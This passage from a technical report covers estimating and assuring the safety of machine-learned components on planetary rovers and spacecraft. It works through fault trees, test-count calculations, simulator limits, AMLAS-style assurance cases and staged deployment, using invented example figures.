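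This repair needs about 20 likelihood ranks to cover the range from one in a million to certainty, and estimates good enough to choose among them. Hihn and colleagues report that JPL engineers working on early designs could hardly distinguish likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent. A team that can place a risk within a factor of two could multiply the estimates and skip the ranks.

| Defect | Can better scales repair it? | What else the team needs |
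|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Mostly | Examples for each rank |
| A low risk that exceeds a high one | Yes | A check of every cell's limits |
| Ties and reversals | Partly | Estimates of probability and loss |
| A hidden total | No | A calculation across all the rows |
| Shared causes | No | A model of how failures depend on one another |
| Wide uncertainty | No | A range beside each likelihood |
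| No failure history | No | Tests in realistic conditions |

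## Probabilistic models and the testing they require

To calculate a rover's total risk, a team needs both a model of how failures combine and the test results that supply the model's numbers. For a learned component, getting those numbers is usually harder than building the model. The second volume of NASA's handbook, by Dezfuli and colleagues, uses fictional missions to show how to analyze individual risks and total risk probabilistically.

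### A fault tree for a collision

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. It joins these failures with AND gates, which require all of them to happen, or OR gates, which require only one.

Suppose a rover has a learned rock detector and, as a backup, a bumper switch that stops the wheels on contact. A damaging collision happens only if the detector misses a rock and the bumper stop also fails. The bumper stop fails if the switch sticks or the stop command gets lost. The table uses invented probabilities for each encounter with a dangerous rock.

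| Event | Gate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the rock | None | From tests | 0.01 |
| The switch sticks | None | From tests | 0.001 |
| The stop command gets lost | None | From tests | 0.001 |
| The bumper stop fails | OR | 1 − 0.999 × 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Damaging collision | AND | 0.01 × 0.002 | 0.00002 |

Over 50 such rocks, the chance of a collision is about 0.1 percent.

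The multiplication in the last row is invalid if the failures share a cause. Suppose half of the lost stop commands happen because the rover's computer is overloaded, and an overload also delays the rock map so that the rover misses the rock. An overload, which has a probability of 0.0005, is then enough to cause a collision. All other causes together add 0.0095 × 0.0015, or about 0.000014. The total is 0.00051 per rock, 26 times the original figure, and the chance of a collision over 50 rocks rises to 2.5 percent.

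Separate tests of the detector and the bumper would not reveal this, because each still fails as often as before. The team has to add the overload to the tree as its own event, joined to the collision by an OR gate. Engineers then list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. Every cut set in the first tree contained two failures, but the overload is a cut set by itself. If the bumper switch cut the motor power directly, without the computer, the overload alone would no longer cause a collision.

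### Models built from a robot's behaviour

A Markov chain represents the order of events and repeated attempts, which a basic fault tree does not. It consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to the others. Suppose each docking attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, a 9 percent chance of a safe retreat, and a 1 percent chance of a collision. Each retreat leads to another attempt with the same odds, so the chance that the robot eventually collides is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1 percent.

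The next step in the chain depends only on the current state. If a bad position estimate caused the first retreat, the second attempt is probably more dangerous than the first, so the team would have to give it a separate state.

Drawing such a model is harder for a learned controller, because engineers may not know in advance which actions it will choose. *Concept* (Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov, 2024) proposes generating the model from the robot's behaviour. Its example is an arm that moves to a test tube, picks it up, carries it and puts it down.

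1. A logger records the position and speed of each joint while the controller runs in simulation.
2. A neural network divides the recording into skills, such as "move" and "pick".
3. A rule-based program lists the parts that the robot used for each skill, how long it used them and how fast they moved.
4. Software builds a fault tree for each skill, using failure probabilities from experts. Parts go under an OR gate unless the robot has a spare, in which case the part and its spare go under an AND gate.
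5. A Markov chain links the skills in order. From each skill, the robot either goes on to the next or fails.

If the four skills had failure probabilities of 0.1, 1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent (invented figures), the arm's probability of finishing the task would be 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.998 × 0.995, or 98.2 percent. If retraining made the arm grip for longer or move faster, the software could recalculate the risk without anyone redrawing the trees.

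Grimmeisen and colleagues have not demonstrated any of this. Their paper describes a design but reports no trained skill detector or calculated risk. The design mainly covers hardware failures. If every motor worked but the controller reached for the wrong tube, the model would have no event for that error. The team plans to inject faults such as flipped bits and sensor noise to find the sequences that lead to software failures. For failures that depend on one another, the team suggests adding Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one event changes when another occurs.

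The second step is a weak point because the neural network that labels the skills can also make mistakes. A wrong label could put the wrong parts in a fault tree, and the final probability would look just as precise.

### From a detection rate to a mission probability

A rover's fault tree needs a probability that the detector will miss a rock, and the obvious source is the detector's test score. For the TU Delft master's thesis *Deep Learning Obstacle Detection on a Planetary Rover*, Spee (2025) tested a small neural network on a European Space Agency rover in an indoor imitation of Martian terrain. Under a single lamp simulating the Sun, the network found 94 percent of rocks over 12 centimetres tall at close range.

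Even a 94 percent detection rate is far from enough on its own. If a mission meets 50 such rocks, the rover gets one look at each, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95.5 percent.

A real rover photographs each rock several times, but the extra images help less if the network repeats its mistakes. Spee assumes 20 images of each rock, taken one second apart and each 10 centimetres closer than the last, and finds that a miss persists about 75 percent of the time.

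The thesis allows for this by treating the 20 images as five independent ones. The same 75 percent can also be used in a chain, in which the network misses the rock in the first image with a probability of 0.06 and in each of the next 19 with a probability of 0.75, but this gives a very different answer.

| Assumption about the 20 images | Chance of missing one rock every time | Chance of at least one such rock in 50 |
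|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | Practically zero |
| Equivalent to five independent images | 0.0000008 | 0.004% |
| Each miss persists with probability 0.75 | 0.00025 | 1.3% |
| Every miss persists | 0.06 | 95.5% |

Spee imagines a 14-day mission that meets two rocks per metre, or about 121,000 in all. With five independent images per rock, the chance of a collision is 9 percent. With the chain, the rover would miss about 31 rocks completely. (One of the thesis's own tables gives a miss probability 13 times lower than its formula does.)

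Even the chain may be too optimistic, because it gives every missed rock the same chance of being found in the next image, including an unusual one that the detector has already missed ten times. To measure how many rocks the detector never finds, a team would have to drive toward many different rocks, because more images of the same ones would not help much.

The 94 percent figure also applies only to one place and one kind of light. Under uniform laboratory lighting, the network found only 82 percent of the large rocks. The training and test images came from the same indoor yard, and Spee chose the version of the network that did best there. The overlap between predicted and true rock areas was 81.5 percent of their combined area on validation images from the yard, but 6.3 percent on real photographs from Mars. A version trained first on Mars photographs reached 21.2 percent on them and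 did almost as well as the chosen version in the yard. These results do not support using the 94 percent figure for a mission to Mars.

A rover can detect a rock and still hit it. Spee steered the rover with a gamepad, so the test did not cover avoidance. Under the lamp, the distance estimates for close rocks were wrong by an average of 32 percent, partly because the stereo camera often failed in shadows.

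### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a team wants to show that a detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough trials that a detector with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

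A team needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001. For small rates, the required number of trials is about 3 divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million |

These rates are the boundaries between likelihood ranks in the invented lunar register. Likelihoods in that register cover a whole mission, so one trial would be one mission. If a mission involves 50 independent encounters with dangerous rocks, the team can test single encounters instead, but it needs about 150,000 of them to show that the mission's risk is below 0.001.

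Even a detector with a true failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials, and so of failing the test. The team can allow one failure, but the test then needs about 4,740 trials. It has to choose the plan before testing starts, because extending the test whenever it dislikes the result would pass bad detectors too often. If the team retrains the detector after a failure, strictly it should restart the test, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

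The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes one picture per second collects 2,995 images in about 50 minutes, but if they show only 30 rocks, they amount to closer to 30 trials than 2,995. Thirty trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 0.1 but not 0.01.

### ERNEST's 26 kilometres

JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) describes a field test of ERNEST (Exploration Rover for Navigating Extreme Sloped Terrain), a four-wheeled prototype 1.2 metres long. In March 2026, the rover covered about 26 kilometres of the Colorado Desert in California, in 37 hours of driving over seven days. Engineers followed it on foot, and JPL reports "minimal intervention" without saying how often they intervened or why.

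The number of interventions greatly affects the failure rate the team can claim. For failures that occur at a constant rate per kilometre, the rule of three works with distance in place of trials. If the engineers never intervened, the team could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 3 / 26 per kilometre, or one intervention every 8.7 kilometres. If they intervened three times, the limit would be about one every 3.4 kilometres.

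JPL is using ERNEST to prepare for Endurance, a proposed lunar rover that would have to drive 2,000 kilometres in four years with less supervision than current Mars rovers, according to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025). Even 26 kilometres without an intervention would be consistent with 230 interventions over 2,000 kilometres. To show a rate below one per 2,000 kilometres, the team would need to drive about 6,000 kilometres without an intervention. At the desert test's average speed of 0.7 kilometres per hour, that would take about a year of nonstop driving.

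Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, since problems tend to cluster on difficult ground. The team drove at dawn, at dusk and at night to reproduce the long shadows near the Moon's poles, which makes the test more useful than its length suggests. But if only a few of the 26 kilometres were driven at night, the evidence for night driving is correspondingly weaker.

*A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026) proposes standard measures for reporting such tests with teams of robots. They include the share of mission time spent in unplanned manual control and the autonomy ratio, which is the share of time that operators can leave a robot alone. A robot that needs two minutes of attention after every 58 minutes alone has an autonomy ratio of 58/60, or 0.97.

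Both measures help with staffing, but neither gives a failure rate. If engineers had controlled ERNEST manually for 1 percent of the 37 hours, they could have made one 22-minute rescue or 44 half-minute corrections. For a risk register, the report should list every intervention with its cause and what would probably have happened without it. It should list interventions that saved time separately from those that prevented an accident, such as the rover driving into a ditch.

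### Whether the autonomy was learned

JPL describes reinforcement learning only for ERNEST's active suspension, which can shift weight between the wheels and lift each one over obstacles. It does not say whether the rover used a learned component on the long drive. A new project is to combine the learned suspension control with long-range navigation, so the two were presumably still separate in March.

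*BEVIO* (Singh, Khattak and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes tests of a position estimator on ERNEST near Plaster City, where JPL's *Desert Field Test With NASA Advanced Rover Prototype* (2026) places the long drive. The estimator matched hand-designed image features and used no trained model. For tests related to Endurance, the rover used its passive suspension. The paper does not date its tests, so they may belong to a separate campaign. Most likely, the 26 kilometres mainly tested conventional navigation, in which case they provide little evidence about learned control.

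The evidence for the learned suspension controller comes from much shorter runs. Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension*, trained separate networks on rocks, steps, sand ripples and slopes, running 24 simulations at once for about a day. They then used the recorded experience to train one network for all four. It ran on the real rover without further training and crossed every kind of obstacle. On a 20-degree slope of dry sand, the rover lost 43 percent of its expected distance to slipping, compared with 82 percent with the passive suspension.

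That is a large improvement, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated attempts. A team can't assign a likelihood rank from one successful climb, because the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after one success is 0.95. Bouton and colleagues leave larger field tests to future work and call formal validation of such controllers an open challenge.

### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

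Since nobody can drive a prototype for thousands of kilometres in every condition, teams have to make each test count for more. One way is to test the component separately in each scenario and weight the results by how often the mission will encounter it. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define the risk as

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the average damage in one scenario, each w is that scenario's share of the mission, and the shares add up to 1. The more common worst-case measure asks only how much damage the most harmful change to an input could do, however unlikely that change is.

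Spee's miss rates, 6 percent in direct sunlight and 18 percent in even light, show how the weighting works when each miss counts as one unit of damage. If a rover spends 80 percent of its time in direct sunlight and 20 percent in even light, the weighted miss rate is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 18, or 8.4 percent. If the shares are reversed, the rate is 15.6 percent. Schwerdtner and colleagues store the result of every test, so a team that changes its landing site can change the weights without running the network again.

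The separate results also show where the component is weak, which the total does not. Errors can differ in the damage they cause, so a missed boulder can count for more than a false alarm.

The method assumes that the team knows the weights and has listed every scenario that matters. If 5 percent of the mission took place in blowing dust that nobody had tested, and the network missed half of the rocks there, the first total would rise from 8.4 to about 10.5 percent. Attacks are a bigger problem because they have no stable frequency to use as a weight. Schwerdtner and colleagues demonstrated the method on 20 networks that classify small photographs of everyday objects, with noise, rain, fog and adversarial changes added to the photographs, but did not test it on a robot.

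### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can run more trials than a field test can. JPL's team sometimes ran thousands of hours of simulated tests for ERNEST in a weekend. But a failure can appear in simulation only if the simulator includes its cause.

The ERNEST rover has already failed for a reason that its simulator did not include. In *Explore Where It Matters* (2026), the rover had to climb a 15-degree slope of damp imitation Martian soil, using controllers trained in a simulation with dry soil. Damp soil keeps wheel tracks, so repeated attempts left deep ruts, and the rover got trapped in them or left the test area. The controllers had deliberately been given unsuitable training. They adapted after each attempt and reached the top on the third try in one case and the fifth in another, but a rover on the Moon or Mars may not get more than one attempt.

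Yet the controller that Bouton and colleagues tested lost less of its expected distance on wet sand than on dry sand. It lost only 30 percent on wet sand, where the passive suspension got stuck completely. Differences between the simulator and the real ground can therefore help or hurt a controller.

Suppose a controller completes 3 million simulated drives without a failure. This shows a failure rate below one in a million in the simulator. If one real drive in 100 crosses soil that the simulator lacks, and half of those drives trap the rover, the real rate is 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times higher. A team could use its few real trials to check the simulator's predictions, for example by comparing predicted and measured wheel slip on several soils. Agreement would support the simulated failure rate only for those soils.

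### Searching for rare failures

Most random simulated drives are uneventful, so a team may instead search for failures by changing the lighting, slope or sensor noise step by step in whichever direction makes the robot perform worse. This can find in hours a failure that random tests would take months to produce. The search shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is, because it tests bad conditions more often than the robot would meet them on the mission.

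To estimate the likelihood of failure from such a search, the team has to weight the results by how often the tested conditions occur in operation, a technique known as importance sampling. Suppose a search finds that a detector often misses rocks that lie in another rock's shadow when the Sun is less than 3 degrees above the horizon, and that one rock in 1,000 on the planned route fits this description. The team simulates 1,000 such rocks, and the detector misses 200. These rocks therefore add 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002, to the overall miss rate. If the team had instead simulated 1,000 rocks chosen at random from the route, it would have had an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures of this kind.

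The estimate of 0.2 is quite precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.175 to 0.225. The figure of one in 1,000 may be far less certain, and if the true share is one in 100, the risk is ten times higher. The calculation also omits any kind of failure that the search did not find. A team can calculate the Sun's height in advance from the date and the route, but it can only estimate from orbital images how many rocks will lie in shadow, and those images may be too coarse to show the rocks.

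## Assurance cases and staged deployment

A team with a failure analysis, test results and a monitor for its learned rock detector still has to decide whether the detector is safe enough to use. The team can justify that decision with an assurance case (often called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In staged deployment, the team gives the detector more autonomy in steps, and each step has to produce the evidence for the next.

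### A short case for a rock detector

In this invented example, a lunar rover will meet 50 dangerous rocks. A learned detector scans camera images for them, and a stereo height check stops the rover if the detector misses one. The team's top claim is that, within the operational domain, the rover has less than a 1 percent chance of hitting a dangerous rock during the mission. The team divides this claim into smaller ones until a test or document can support each.

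| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The rover drives only on slopes below 15 degrees, with the Sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon | Route maps, calculated Sun angles, and tests of a rule that stops the rover outside these limits |
| Data | The images cover the whole domain and have correct labels | Image counts for each combination of slope, Sun angle and rock size; a second person's labels for a random sample |
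| Model | The detector misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous rocks | 4 misses among 1,000 independent test rocks, for a 95 percent upper limit of 0.9 percent |
| Monitor | The stereo check misses fewer than 1 percent of the rocks that the detector misses | No failures on 300 such rocks |
| Updates | The rover runs only versions that have passed these tests | Signed release records and a trial of restoring the old version |

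If the model and monitor claims are true, the chance of hitting any one rock is below 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance of hitting any of 50 rocks is below about 0.5 percent. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the monitor claim covers only rocks that the detector has already missed. But this also means that the monitor claim has to be tested on missed rocks, and a detector that misses 4 rocks in 1,000 would need about 75,000 rocks to produce 300 misses. The team would probably choose difficult rocks instead, and would then have to show that these resemble the rocks on the Moon.

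Suppose a reviewer finds that every image with the Sun below 20 degrees came from a simulator whose shadows are too soft. Real shadows could hide rocks from the detector and degrade the stereo check. If 5 of the 50 rocks lay in such shadows, the detector missed 10 percent of them, and the stereo check failed on 30 percent of those misses, the chance of a collision would exceed 14 percent and the top claim would be false.

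The team could collect images with real low-Sun shadows, or it could narrow the domain to Sun angles of at least 20 degrees. Near the Moon's equator, the narrower domain would rule out driving for about 30 hours after each sunrise and another 30 before each sunset. Near the poles, the Sun never gets that high, so the rover could not drive at all.

### Where the matrix and the FMEA enter

FMEA results show which claims the assurance case needs. If labeling a shadowed boulder "flat" is a critical failure, the case needs a claim about missed boulders and another about the check that should catch them. The team can confirm that every critical row in the FMEA has a corresponding claim.

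The risk matrix helps set the 1 percent target in the top claim, based on the consequence of a collision and the highest likelihood the project will accept. The likelihood rank in the risk register may rest on the team's own judgement, so it is not evidence that the detector meets this target. The team should base the rank on the evidence, and can update the residual risk after the tests.

### The six stages of AMLAS

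*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method developed at the University of York for building the assurance case alongside the model.

| Stage | What the team does | Example for the rock detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must help meet | Detect dangerous rocks in time for the rover to stop |
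| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Find 99 percent of rocks over 25 centimetres, at every Sun angle in the domain |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check the data | Photograph rocks in real low-Sun shadows |
| 4. Model learning | Train several models, choose one and record the reasons | Prefer the model that misses fewer large rocks |
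| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently of its developers | Use images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and plan for errors | Drive the rover toward rocks in a test yard |

In stage 3 of AMLAS, the team collects separate data for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and keep the data hidden from the developers. Otherwise, the developers could train the model to handle one difficult image without fixing the wider weakness it revealed. AMLAS requires more independence between development and verification for more critical models, up to verification by a separate team or organisation.

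A complete dataset is rarely possible. In one of the AMLAS examples, a detector must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team has to find the gaps in its data and explain why they are acceptable.

In stage 6, the team keeps a log of the wrong inputs and outputs it expects and designs a response to each. Much of this can come from the FMEA. AMLAS also calls for monitoring, during operation, the assumptions behind the case, such as the assumed range of lighting.

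AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled data before deployment, so it suits a rock detector better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, so if the hazard analysis missed a hazard, a team could complete all six stages and still have an unsafe rover. The process also involves considerable paperwork, with 34 items of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system.

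### A safety case for satellites that detect fires

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a design for eight small satellites. Each satellite uses an onboard neural network to detect fires in its images and sends a short text alert to the ground. The hazards are that emergency services miss a fire or respond to a false alert.

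The system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95 percent of the active fires that the satellites photograph. It must also raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The team allocated part of each requirement to the network, except for the three-hour limit, which depends mostly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly it can transmit.

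Because of this division, a safety case for a learned component needs to be accompanied by one for the whole system. The network could identify every fire in its images while the system failed to report a fire that started between passes, so the system's case has to cover that possibility. Hawkins and colleagues call theirs the first fully developed safety case for a learned component, although the pedestrian detector's case appeared a year earlier.

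### Thales Alenia Space's criticism and Aerosafe

In *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, Petrucci (2025), of the spacecraft manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, argues that AMLAS does not fully fit the ECSS processes for verification, validation and review, and presents an extension called Aerosafe. According to the PASSIONS Consortium, ECSS software development does not provide for the repeated cycles in which developers train, evaluate and improve a model. This is a likely source of the mismatch. If a team retrains its detector after a design review, the reviewers' approval may not cover the retrained model.

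Aerosafe places the training, verification and deployment work within the ECSS reviews. Teams must track every version of the data and state how confident they are in each part of the safety case. For software in criticality categories A and B, independent reviewers also check the requirements, data and model. Basic testing and documentation are enough for category C, but category A requires much more, including formal verification (mathematical proof that the model has a stated property), redundancy and continuous monitoring.

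Petrucci's table puts mission-critical failures in category A, while the ECSS handbook normally assigns category B to software that could cause the loss of a mission. A rover team would have to settle this difference before choosing its tests. Petrucci reports no trial of Aerosafe on a mission, and lists changing data, rare events and opaque decisions among the open problems.

### ESA's verification projects

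The ESA-funded PASSIONS project tested tools for verifying learned components. The team found that most worked only for particular network designs, were hard to use and could not yet handle problems of industrial size. Verifying the whole system looked more promising, but the methods for doing so were not part of normal development work.

The PASSIONS team would require formal verification for highly critical software, along with testing and a safety cage. A project that followed this advice in 2023 might have found no suitable verification tool for its network, and its safety argument would then have had to rely more on the cage. The consortium had not yet applied its method to a real mission.

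A newer ESA project with KP Labs and Airbus began in April 2025 and aims to extend the ECSS handbook. It covers detecting faults in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera, and observing Earth. The two talks that ESA lists for spring 2026 are both about telemetry. Results on camera navigation would be more relevant to a rover.

### Separate scales for readiness and trust

In 2022, Hobbs and colleagues proposed the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which rate a system on two scales from 1 to 9. The readiness scale covers the software, its tests, its place in the mission and its interface with operators. The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions. The table summarises five of the nine levels.

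| Level | Readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea without code | The designer accepts the expected performance |
| 3 | Early code works in simple simulations | A tester accepts and understands the performance |
| 5 | The software works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator does so in a simulated environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in space or a close equivalent | An operator does so in real operations |
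| 9 | The system has succeeded on several missions | The whole community of operators does so, even in conditions known to cause errors |

The scales are separate because trust and readiness can diverge. Operators might trust a rock detector after one impressive demonstration, even though nobody has tested it in long shadows, or refuse to use a well-tested detector after a single false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is how well the system can do its job. A high trust level is therefore not evidence for the safety claims in an assurance case.

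The readiness scale also appears to contain a mistake. Its description of level 7 software repeats the phrase "early prototypes" from level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. A team should correct this before using the scale.

### From simulation to orbit

The October 2026 framework by Hobbs and colleagues gives a more practical sequence of tests. It covers how a spacecraft decides and acts but leaves perception to future work. The table takes its steps and platforms from the framework, but the conditions for moving to the next step are invented examples for a rock detector.

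| Step | Test platform | Possible condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations on a computer | The detector misses fewer than 5 percent of simulated rocks |
| Detailed simulation | A model checked against data from the real vehicle | It misses fewer than 1 percent, even at the edges of the domain |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor connected to a simulator | Every rock map arrives within half a second |
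| Hardware in the loop | The same, with real control boards, sensors or actuators | The rover stops safely when a camera or motor fails |
| Robotic emulation | Robot arms, drones or air bearings that imitate the vehicle's motion | The detector misses fewer than 1 percent of real rocks |
| Flight | The vehicle in space | Supervised drives agree with the predictions |

Hobbs and colleagues say each phase has qualification criteria but give no numerical thresholds, so each project has to set its own. At every step, the software's commands should affect the inputs it receives next, so replaying recorded data is not enough.

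The team applied the framework to a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The satellite had to keep a sensor near its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with other hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team skipped robotic emulation because the network used no cameras.

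In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target when the Sun came too close, as intended. Its motion closely matched the simulations and ground tests, but the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. The match therefore shows that the simulators could reproduce the flight, which is easier than predicting it. Eight hardware tests are also too few to show that failures are rare, because even eight successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 percent.

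### Phases for lunar construction robots

The framework makes the test conditions more realistic at each step. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (Dickinson, Grouchy and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes giving the robot more authority once it is on the Moon.

| Phase | Who controls the robot | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers, in simulations and ground tests | Set benchmarks for each task |
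| I | Operators on Earth, while the autonomous software advises | Check the robot and collect lunar data |
| II | The software, while operators approve its plans and can stop it | Compare it with human operators on the same tasks |
| III | The software, with periodic human checks | Work without routine approval |

To leave a phase, the robot must complete a planned number of trials of each task and meet the benchmarks. The team tests single actions first, such as gripping an object, then combinations of actions, then responses to problems such as a missed grip. The number of trials depends on how much harm a failure could do.

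The first proposed use is a robotic arm on a stationary lander, which would try autonomous work after its main mission. Dickinson and colleagues set a minimum of ten trials for each task. They assume a positioning error of 0.1 percent and calculate a confidence interval of 0.7 percent after ten trials, but this interval describes the average positioning error, not the chance of failure. Ten successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of 26 percent. They give a 99.7 percent success rate as a general example, and demonstrating it with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,000 trials without a failure.

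Ten trials may be reasonable for an arm that cannot hurt anyone and has already done its main job, but they would be far too few for a robot working beside astronauts. A rover team could use the October 2026 steps before launch and the lunar phases after landing.

The 2007 Orbital Express mission is a precedent for increasing authority gradually. It began by waiting for approval between commands, and by its last scenario, one spacecraft approached, captured and serviced another without human intervention. But keeping every approval step is not always safer. Experience with robotic software on the space station suggests that frequent requests for approval can make operators complacent.

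The Mars rover teams also kept the rover's existing checks when they added AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for the rover's laser to study. Its developers gave it additional checks to keep the laser from hitting the rover. When a fault once pointed the camera at the sky, AEGIS found no rocks and stopped without firing the laser.

### Cases written to justify a decision

Critics can object that a team writes an assurance case to confirm a decision it has already made, choosing the top claim first and then looking for evidence to support it. Close to launch, with most of the money spent, everyone involved has a reason to find the evidence sufficient, and a neat diagram of claims can make a weak argument look thorough.

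The structure of a case does not prevent this, but it makes the argument easier to challenge. A reviewer can accept the claim about the data and reject the claim about the monitor, which is hard to do with a single statement that the detector is safe. The team can also set the pass marks before testing, so that nobody can later relax the limit to 3 percent to pass a detector that misses 2 percent of rocks.

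Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance case templates for the UK's defence laboratory. They ask teams to record defeaters, which are reasons their own claims might fail. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, as when the rock detector misses 30 of 1,000 test rocks. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the 1,000 test images turn out to show only 40 different rocks.

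Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the doubts to consider. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. For the rover, one engineer could spend a week trying to show that the detector is unsafe. Each doubt should stay in the case with an owner and a note of what evidence would settle it. If a doubt is still unresolved at launch, a named person should accept it, as with any other risk.

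A team may record only the doubts it can easily answer, so independent review is still necessary. NASA used two engineers from outside the project to assess the Webb telescope's overall risk. Reviewers of a learned detector need the raw test results and the power to ask for new tests, and they should report to someone with no stake in the launch date. But independent reviewers can't supply missing knowledge. If nobody has photographed rocks in the shadows at the landing site, the reviewers won't know how the detector performs there either.

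### Reopening the case after retraining

AMLAS requires teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Dickinson and colleagues also require recertification when the algorithm or its surroundings change, though a team may get credit for earlier trials that still apply. Moving a rover to a new site or adding a second rover nearby could require new trials. Hobbs and colleagues say concrete verification steps do not yet exist for models that engineers retrain periodically on the ground.

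Suppose the rover team retrains its detector on dusty images. The domain claim may still hold, but the data claim needs a check of the new images and labels, and the model claim needs new test results. The monitor claim also needs new evidence, which is easy to overlook because the stereo check has not changed. The old evidence came from 300 rocks that the previous detector missed. The new detector may miss different rocks, including some that the stereo check can't detect.

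The hidden test images also stop providing an independent test if the developers learn which ones the detector failed on and retrain it to fix those failures. A team that updates its detector every month and wants 1,000 new test rocks each time needs 12,000 a year. If it can't get that many, it could retrain less often. It could also run each new version alongside the old one, while the old one still controls the wheels, and compare their outputs until it has enough evidence to switch.
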